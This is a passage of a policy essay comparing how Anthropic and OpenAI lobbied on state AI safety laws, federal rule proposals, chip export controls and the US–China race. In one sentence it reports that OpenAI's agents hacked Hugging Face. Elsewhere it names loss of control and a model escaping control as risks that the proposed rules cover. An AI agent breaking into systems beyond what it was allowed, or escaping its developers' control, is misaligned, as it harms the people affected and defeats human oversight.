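Lehane later said OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, according to a press report reposted by Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but if he was right, OpenAI's acceptance of the signed laws is poor evidence that it changed its mind, because it had helped make them milder.

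### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it that month as too broad and said it could be a risk for smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and signed it in December, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. He left out Clark's criticism, but Anthropic had not reversed its position, because Clark had criticised a different version from the one it supported.

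Amodei also claimed some credit for SB 315, an Illinois transparency law from early 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had defended SB 1047 two years earlier, said OpenAI's record on state legislation before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". He thought its approach in Illinois was more like a deliberate reset.

OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A published plan would have helped a court decide whether a developer had been careless under Anthropic's 2024 deterrence model, whereas SB 3444 would have made publication help shield a careless developer from liability. The bill would have protected Anthropic too, so Anthropic's opposition is better evidence of its sincerity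 than its support for rules it already followed.

### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay on aviation-style rules. The framework set out developers' duties in more detail than the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

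These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research in ways that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report twice a year on the remaining risks. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish its own assessment. Penalties for skipping the tests or failing to report incidents would rise with the company's global revenue.

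The framework also covered contractors in its whistleblower rules, whereas Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to exclude them. It would not give developers immunity from state liability law in return for complying with federal rules.

Anthropic was more cautious about the power to block a model in its framework than Amodei was in his essay. It offered legislators a range of options and said they could begin with a lighter version. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would need a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and could not act on its own judgment of the danger.

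Anthropic also wanted stronger state rules. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local lobbying, told WIRED that disclosure and self-reporting were no longer enough to make the most powerful models safe.

### A "DMV for AI"

In August David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, compared Amodei's plan to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. According to Kahn, he said that models would pile up waiting for tests and approval while China carried on without the same constraints. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes more of his remarks, in which he attacked the idea of an AI version of FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. He called its supposed independence a "total fig leaf" for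 a new agency that would approve models before release.

That description fits Amodei's essay better than Anthropic's framework. Amodei wrote about aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. Under the framework, an evaluator would regularly review a developer's models and risk reports, and the agency could intervene if something was wrong. The developer would not need a permit before each release, though the process could still delay one, particularly if the agency had already found a violation.

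Later in 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill with an even narrower blocking power. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge. Companies could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the findings.

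Punto Informatico confused harm with the risk of harm when it argued that such a law would be nearly useless because none of the year's incidents involving AI agents had killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. The government could act before anyone was hurt, although it would be very hard to prove in court that an unreleased model posed an imminent danger. Anthropic had also accepted in July 2024 that the state could step in when a catastrophe was imminent, so the draft's provisions on blocking models went little further than the company's position two years earlier. The main addition was outside evaluation, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

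Anthropic's requests therefore became weaker as they became more specific, from the essay to the framework to the draft bill. Commercial capture would predict this, since a company can sound strict in public while asking legislators for less. The pattern is also consistent with strategic adaptation, because a draft bill needs votes in Congress and the president opposed AI legislation.

Amodei's next public proposal was stricter still. On 30 November he asked Congress for five rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). They included mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and the same access for evaluators as for employees. The government could stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days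 before using a more capable model to help build its successors. States could add stricter rules.

### OpenAI and California's 2026 bills

OpenAI moved in the same direction in September. On the day it called for mandatory national rules, it endorsed four California bills awaiting Newsom's decision, according to an article by Nair on the news site Forkast. SB 813 would require independent assessments of AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. The other two concerned child safety and biological threats.

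The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier position that biological risks were a federal matter. The company had now endorsed state action on both biological risks and outside assessment.

OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so its change of position could plausibly be sincere. But it endorsed the bills only after the legislature had passed them, when opposing them would have been embarrassing and supporting them committed the company to little unless Newsom signed.

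### Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast

Amodei's June 2026 essay came 22 months after he had forecast that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The timing fits that forecast well, but the condition had not been met. Anthropic conceded in its framework that the discipline of evaluating and governing AI "is young" and that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

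By then the danger had arrived, in the form of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Amodei may have decided that the country could no longer wait for best practices to emerge, which would be a reasonable response to new evidence. But that decision would also mean accepting part of the case for SB 1047, whose supporters had argued that the state should act before the science was settled.

Amodei also wrote that disclosure laws would produce evidence that lawmakers could use to design stricter rules. That theory had hardly been tested by the time he proposed such rules. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first summary of safety incidents in January 2027. Amodei's main evidence came instead from a model that Anthropic had built and announced itself.

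### Codifying existing practice, or a first step

The simplest explanation for the companies' support of the transparency laws is that the laws required them to change little. Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed, and Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments. Even the 2026 proposals partly described what Anthropic was already doing. The company says it submits its models to government testers in the United States and Britain before release.

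Writing a voluntary practice into law still has some value. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew, and the law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But a company's support for a law that requires what it already does is little evidence of whether it would accept an expensive one.

The other reading is that Anthropic saw disclosure as a first step. Some evidence for this dates from before the laws passed. In October 2024 the company called its own safety policy a prototype for regulation and said that transparency would not be enough. When it endorsed SB 53, it named ways to strengthen the law. It also later asked for rules stricter than its own practice. In November 2026 it was planning to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research on future ones, while Amodei was asking Congress to require at least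 60 days.

Both readings can be true, since a company can start by supporting a law that is easy to comply with and later want a more demanding one. The evidence for the first-step reading is fairly good for Anthropic, despite its retreat in July 2025 and the narrow blocking power in its draft bill. The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI, which spent 2025 asking for other commitments to count in place of state rules and did not endorse mandatory outside assessment until September 2026.

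## Export controls on AI chips

Anthropic has argued since 2023 for controlling the supply chain behind advanced AI, and by 2025 it was asking for limits on particular chips. OpenAI also supported strict controls on China but wanted American chips to be easier to buy almost everywhere else. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, publicly opposed Anthropic's position. The US government changed its policy on sales to China several times.

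### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data. Large training runs need both because they split the work among thousands of connected chips. Gregory Allen, a chip-policy researcher, told the House science committee that Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 degraded to comply with the rules. The government banned sales of the H800 to China a year later, and in 2024 Nvidia brought out another chip for that market, the H20. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips.

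AI developers need more than chips, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) credits Chinese laboratories with talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. Governments can't easily stop ideas from crossing borders, and data is easy to copy. Advanced chips are easier to control because they are physical goods, and only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can make them or the machines that produce them.

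In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He accepted that smugglers could bring in tens of thousands of chips, but thought a country that could hide $1 billion of trade would struggle to hide $10 billion.

Amodei argued that developers spend the savings from better methods on smarter models, in response to the objection that such methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. For example, if a new method cuts the cost of reaching a given score on a coding test from $10 million to $5 million, a company will still spend $10 million or more to get a higher score. This holds only while extra computing power keeps producing models worth paying for, but so far developers have behaved as he describes.

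### Why a weak chip mattered

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at the arithmetic used in training, but its fast memory makes it good at generating text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose the weights fill 80 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. The chip can then produce at most 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. In a busy data centre, the chip can use each read of the weights to serve many users at once, so arithmetic speed matters more, but memory speed is still an important limit.

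Text generation is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards what worked. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing power, so a chip that is poor for the first stage of training can be valuable for this later one. Anthropic's case for controlling the H20 was based on this point. In July 2025 Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei could not produce enough chips.

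Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites press reports that China received a million H20s in 2024, worth $12 billion, and that Chinese firms later ordered another 1.3 million. These figures can't be compared directly with Amodei's "millions of chips", because an H20 is not equivalent to an H100. Still, if smuggling tens of thousands of chips was tolerable and acquiring millions was not, legal H20 sales were a bigger problem than smuggling.

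### The three tiers of the diffusion rule

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of frontier models that sorted countries into three tiers.

The United States and 18 other countries, including Australia, Canada, France and Germany, were in Tier 1 and kept almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in Tier 3 and faced an effective ban. Every other country was in Tier 2. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that each Tier 2 country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. H20s did not count towards the cap.

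Orders of fewer than about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count against a Tier 2 country's allowance. Thirty buyers in one such country could each have ordered just under that number and together bought as many chips as the allowance permitted, without using any of it.

The caps were unpopular with companies that wanted to build abroad. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable", though it added that American industry did not oppose stronger export controls in this field. Oracle had an obvious interest because it sells cloud computing and was OpenAI's partner in Stargate, but independent analysts objected too. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued against the chip restrictions.

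### Amodei's case before March 2025

In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate to secure the AI supply chain. On 6 January 2025, nine days before the diffusion rule was issued, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They called for strong export controls as part of a plan to keep the United States ahead of China.

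Amodei and Pottinger warned that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still buy American chips. They argued that these countries should get the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. Sceptics said that these countries would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that there was no noteworthy cluster of Huawei's AI chips outside China, which suggested that Huawei had none to spare.

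Later that month DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's share price fell 17%. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less computing power.

Amodei disagreed. In his essay he estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's V3, the earlier model on which it built R1, came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, so a lower cost was to be expected. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were probably smuggled H100s, some were H800s shipped before the ban, and others were H20s, which were still legal, though Amodei thought they should be banned. He called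 the controls more "existentially important" than before (404 Media, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*).

His use of DeepSeek as evidence was not entirely consistent. In the essay he wrote that DeepSeek's resources had not been much more limited than those of American developers, and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. In the newspaper article, he and Pottinger had cited a Chinese AI executive's complaint about the chip embargo as evidence that the controls were working. Anthropic's April comment attributed a nearly identical complaint to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The essay and the article can both be right if DeepSeek had stockpiled chips before the bans and expected shortages later, but then its success in January 2025 is weak evidence of how well the controls would work once they took full effect.

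A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, raised a different problem, that China could simply steal the first very powerful models. A charitable reply in the discussion was that China would still lack the chips to run them at scale. In March, Anthropic told the White House that the theft of even one frontier model could badly damage the whole system of export controls, and asked for better security at AI companies.

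### The two submissions of March 2025

Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for the AI Action Plan on 6 March, a week before OpenAI sent the submission in which Lehane asked for preemption. Both companies made detailed proposals on exports.

| Subject | Anthropic, 6 March | OpenAI, 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| China | Keep the controls and extend them to the H20 | Keep strict controls, and perhaps extend them to chips for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning |
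| Other countries | Make those at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the US before they host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips | Enlarge the top tier, and keep the middle tier for countries with a history of letting chips leak |
| Quantities | Lower the 1,700-H100 threshold (about $40 million) for orders that escape review | End country caps on computing power |
| Model weights | Restrict exports of certain weights | Balance any controls against the goal of spreading American models |
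| Enforcement | More money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports | Help middle-tier countries improve security, and encourage chips with built-in protections |

Anthropic and OpenAI were closer on China than their reputations suggest. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that the government "could" restrict certain chips, and the H20 was an obvious example of the chips he described. Anthropic went further, naming the H20 and strongly recommending action.

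The two companies disagreed mainly about countries outside the top tier. Anthropic saw these countries as possible routes for smuggling, and wanted them to align their export rules with America's and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. OpenAI's Lehane saw most of them as potential customers. He proposed applying a "commercial growth lens", in which the total addressable market was the whole world apart from China and its few allies, and the serviceable addressable market was the countries that would prefer to build on democratic AI. Under his proposal, a country could enter the top tier if it posed a fairly low risk of diverting chips and committed to using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom.

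Lehane had a serious argument for pursuing market share. A country that builds its data centres and software around Chinese products may be hard to win back, and Beijing may gain influence over it. He wanted the United States to promote its own chips and coordinate international bans on Huawei's. This argument is strongest if China has chips to sell. In its April comment, Anthropic put the performance per watt of Huawei's newest chip at half that of Nvidia's best. A year later it cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, Huawei could not have supplied many of the countries offended by the caps, at least in the short term.

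In its comment of 29 April, Anthropic urged the administration to keep the diffusion rule without pausing it, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips. It also made its March proposal slightly more favourable to Tier 2 countries, suggesting that those with good security could obtain more chips by signing an agreement with Washington. This was closer to OpenAI's idea of helping countries move up a tier. The agreements would now also have to address remote access, where a Chinese company rents American chips in another country over the internet.

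On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, against Anthropic's wishes. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promised stronger controls on chips in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*, the administration promised a replacement, and months of uncertainty followed.

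### Nvidia's objections

In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a post about its comment, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way.

The press had reported the incidents, but Nvidia had a point about their relevance. In the article that Anthropic cited for the baby bump, the smuggled goods were about 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. Anthropic also cited a ring that sent 53,000 banned chips to China, worth $12 million, or roughly $230 each. An H100 cost more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures, so the ring's chips can't have been advanced AI chips. A case in Singapore was much better evidence. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors there had alleged a $390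 million scheme to move servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a more substantial objection in May 2025, arguing that the controls had failed because they cost American companies sales and encouraged China to develop its own chips. Every Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia is a potential customer for Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better products. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a RealClearPolicy article hostile to Amodei, similarly argues that the United States should have been getting its rivals "hooked on" American technology.

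Anthropic's main answer to the objection that export controls speed up China's chip industry is that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls, and Anthropic argues that selling it American chips won't change that goal. This is persuasive about China's intentions, but the controls could still have sped up its progress by leaving Chinese buyers with no alternative to domestic chips. In 2026 Anthropic added that selling chips to China may help Huawei win customers abroad, because Huawei can export its own chips if American ones meet demand in China.

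In June 2025 Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei angrily denied saying anything like this. Huang's accusation goes further than the documents, in which Anthropic asks for limits on China and on countries that might supply it with chips, not on other American developers.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

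The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025, and Anthropic applauded the decision. In July the administration said it would approve licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In a statement that month, Anthropic praised most of the AI Action Plan but objected to the reversal.

In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the US government to keep strict export controls on China. In August, Sam Altman told reporters that his instinct was that export controls would not work, because China might build its own factories or find other ways around them. His remark suggests that he had less faith in the controls than the submission implied, but it is not a clear reversal, because he did not ask the government to end them.

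In December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), this was the company's second-best AI chip, and the government would receive payment in exchange for allowing the sales. The other conditions, according to PYMNTS, were limits on volume, testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reported that a rule formalising the more flexible licensing policy took effect on 15 January.

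Anthropic had wanted to ban a chip that was weak at training, and the government was now willing to allow sales of one that was strong at both training and text generation. That month, at Davos, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was criticizing the sales plans of Nvidia, an Anthropic supplier that had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

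The new policy had little immediate effect. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Mayer Brown had warned that China might not welcome the chips. If Beijing was discouraging purchases, that would support Anthropic's claim that American sales would not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. It would also suggest that Chinese officials considered the chip shortage easier to tolerate than Anthropic did.

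### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to sell its services in China, but a Chinese company could still use Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China or any other country where it did not offer Claude, regardless of where the customer operated.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of that. Outsiders can't check the estimate, and Anthropic benefits from appearing principled. But no law required the ban, and the lost customers could go to a competitor.

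The ban also protected Anthropic's products from distillation, in which a developer collects a better model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Foreign subsidiaries gave Chinese companies a convenient way to collect those answers. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who had joined Anthropic, said in the Senate that December that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to make up for their shortage of computing power (Chhabra, 2025). The ban is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue in the short term, but weaker evidence that it expected to lose money in the long run.

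### How the companies stood in 2026

In its paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic still wanted tighter controls. It asked the government to act against smuggling, gaps in the controls on chip-making tools, and Chinese use of foreign data centres. It cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This was possible because the law covers selling a chip but not renting it remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted that Congress had taken an interest in this gap by January.

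Smuggling had also become bigger than the baby-bump story suggested. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At the H100 price Anthropic had used, that sum would buy at most about 100,000 chips, well above the "few tens of thousands" that Amodei had been prepared to tolerate but far short of millions.

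One part of Anthropic's position changed. In April 2025 it had urged Trump to preserve the diffusion rule, including its caps on foreign computing power. In May 2026 it did not recommend restoring the caps, and it now encouraged the administration to promote American AI hardware and models around the world. OpenAI had made a similar argument in March 2025. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic adapted its strategy because the administration had abandoned the rule and was committed to exports. Anthropic kept the recommendations aimed directly at China.

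OpenAI's position in 2026 is less clear. Anthropic's paper lists it among the companies that had condemned distillation attacks, but a company can object to others copying its models without wanting tighter limits on chip sales. OpenAI's March 2025 submission is still better evidence of what it wanted from the controls.

### Conviction or advantage

Anthropic has clear commercial reasons to support export controls. The controls hold back Chinese developers that offer cheaper models, and they may leave more chips for American buyers. In its April comment, Anthropic said that American laboratories were short of chips and that the industry could not build enough data centres at home and abroad at the same time. It wanted the coming construction to happen "in America and by American firms", a group that includes Anthropic. Anthropic also uses chips made by Google and Amazon, so a quarrel with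 Nvidia is less risky for it.

But Chinese competition can't explain why the two companies differ. OpenAI has the same Chinese rivals and would also benefit from more chips at home, yet it worked less on restricting sales and more on opening markets. Amodei also raised the issue of the chip supply chain in July 2023, well before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. By 2026 his position had put Anthropic at odds with an important supplier and given the White House another reason to distrust it. RealClearPolicy quotes a former Trump official who called the company a "safe haven for Biden officials". Because the position hurt Anthropic in these ways, conviction is a more likely explanation, although that does not show the policy is right.

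The main reason for doubt is how Anthropic interprets evidence. It says the controls are working when Chinese models fall behind, and it blames loopholes and asks for tighter controls when they catch up. Both explanations may be correct, but a company that had reached its view through evidence should be able to describe a result that would change it. For instance, Anthropic could say beforehand that it would count against the controls if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models using mostly Chinese chips and without distillation. Its position would then look less like a fixed commitment or a commercial preference.

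Another good test of Anthropic's support for export controls would be a control that restricted its own expansion. The diffusion rule's foreign caps affected it little as long as it planned to build mainly in the United States. Its support would be more impressive if it backed similar limits on countries where it had money or data centres at stake, including those in the Gulf. OpenAI could be tested on its own proposal to give countries unrestricted access if they commit to democratic AI principles. If market share is a means of spreading those principles, OpenAI should be willing to lose a large customer that signs up to them and then ignores them.

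## Competition with China and the pace of development

Export controls slow China down but don't settle how fast American developers should go. OpenAI and Anthropic both initially said they wanted to avoid a race to build advanced AI. By 2025 both were telling the White House that the United States had to stay ahead in that race, and in early 2026 both dropped written promises that might have held them back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

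### Early promises about racing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of work on AGI could become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

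The promise depended largely on OpenAI's judgement, since the company would decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. OpenAI also argued in the charter for going fast, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocating safety would not be enough to give it influence. Still, the promise mattered to how the company presented itself. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

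In June 2023, a few weeks after his first Senate testimony, Altman spoke by video to an AI conference in Beijing. He praised China's researchers, said that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, and called for the United States and China to cooperate. This was consistent with his proposal in May for an international inspectorate, which could hardly have worked without China.

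Anthropic's early position was more about its own behaviour than China's. In March 2023, it explained in "Core views on AI safety" that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to customers only once the best public models were nearly as capable. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delay may have cost Anthropic a great deal, although nobody can know how well an early Claude would have sold.

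Andy Matuschak, an independent technology researcher, found the document unpersuasive. He wrote in his notes that Anthropic had not discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If Anthropic expected to resist these incentives, he thought it needed to explain how. He also wanted to know how the company would affect other laboratories.

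In a 2023 document, Anthropic described holding a model back while it was well ahead of the public ones, but did not promise to stay behind forever. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests, some people accused it of breaking its word. The 2023 document doesn't support quite so strong a charge, but Anthropic was now helping to set the pace of a field it had not wanted to speed up.

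### OpenAI's account of China

Altman's emphasis had changed by 25 July 2024, when he wrote in the Washington Post about who would control the future of AI. He described a choice, with "no third option", between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian states used it to extend their power. He called for better security at AI companies, a large programme to build data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.

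He had not given up on cooperation. He wrote that the United States would have to talk to China to set norms, and he again mentioned the atomic energy agency as one possible model. But in the Post, cooperation was a qualification to an argument about winning, whereas it had been his main subject in Beijing.

Chris Lehane's submission to the White House in March 2025 went further. He contrasted democratic AI with the authoritarian AI he said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to build, described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it to Huawei. He did not propose cooperating with China on safety. He cited China as a reason for many of OpenAI's requests, including relief from US state laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Lehane wrote that the race would effectively be over if American developers lost that freedom while Chinese developers kept it.

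A real danger can justify several policies at once. But the race with China had also become useful to OpenAI, which used it in its copyright argument to present a dispute with authors and publishers as a matter of national security.

### The entente argument

Amodei had wanted America to keep its lead since at least 2023. He gave his fuller reasoning in October 2024, in a short passage of his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", most of which is about the good that AI could do. He called the plan an entente strategy, after the alliances of the early twentieth century, and credited the idea to work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. With one later addition, the argument runs as follows:

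1. Powerful AI could give the states that have it a decisive military advantage, and it could help autocrats to watch and manipulate their own people. Democracies should therefore get it first.
2. A coalition of democracies can gain a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making tools from its adversaries.
3. The coalition uses AI to become militarily superior. It also offers the benefits of AI to countries that support it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace.
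4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same offer than by competing with a stronger coalition.
5. The lead also buys time. If a shortage of chips holds autocracies back by a few years, democracies can spend part of that time building AI more carefully and still finish first.

Amodei added the fifth step after the 2024 passage, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI. The step is in tension with the second, because a coalition scaling up as fast as it can loses a month of its lead for every month it spends on caution. The two are compatible only if the lead is long and somebody has the authority to decide when to use it up.

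In its own submission of March 2025, Anthropic wrote of American "dominance", using the administration's word. In January 2025 Donald Trump had signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House asked for comments in the same terms. Dominance by one country sounds like a different aim from the entente, which was supposed to be a coalition that shared its gains. But Anthropic's requests were largely the same as Amodei's in 2023, including a secure chip supply and government testing of models for dangers to national security.

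### Does the entente provoke the race it fears?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argued that the entente strategy was against the United States' own security interests. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His main point was that nobody knows how to control AGI. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if the first AGI escapes its makers' control, both sides lose, no matter who built it. In his view, an entente that scales up quickly would bring that outcome closer.

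Amodei replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explained neither why he believed AI can be built safely nor how he would find out if he was wrong. Tegmark and Amodei disagree more about whether careful companies can make AI safe in the time available than about China. If Tegmark is right about safety, a bigger lead over China is worth very little.

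Other critics worry about how China will react. Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), asks what Beijing would do if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expects to be permanently subordinate has a strong reason to take risks while it still can. China's first public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a veiled appeal to contain China.

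Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, made the point more moderately in a letter to the Straits Times. He accepted that the export controls might be sound, but thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He suggested talking about what both sides stood to lose.

The usual reply is that China would race anyway. Bauschard concedes that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. In 2017, well before the chip controls or Amodei's essays, China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. But a country with that ambition can still move faster or slower, and with more or less caution, and American policy might influence both. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, which suggests there is something to negotiate about.

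*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes how researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and Tegmark's institute modeled the race as a game between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much harm losing control would do, and whether the prize exists at all. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but don't trust each other. In the case that most resembles Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to close the gap.

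According to the article, the model's way out of that last case is for the laggard to start seeing a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The model can only show what follows from its assumptions, but it does highlight an imbalance in Amodei's September essay, which by the newspaper's count has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

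### Can democracies keep a lead?

Bauschard also asks which capabilities make up a lead in AI, how large the lead must be, and how long it must last. The entente argument mostly assumes that having the best model is what counts. A country might have the best model and still fall behind in manufacturing, energy or the number of businesses that use AI.

Some evidence supports his doubts. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures reported by Fortune in which three Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement company, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Chinese open models also made up 41% of downloads the previous year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. This complicates the third step of the entente, in which other countries support the coalition to get access to its AI. A country that can download a nearly equivalent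 Chinese model for free has less reason to accept the coalition's terms.

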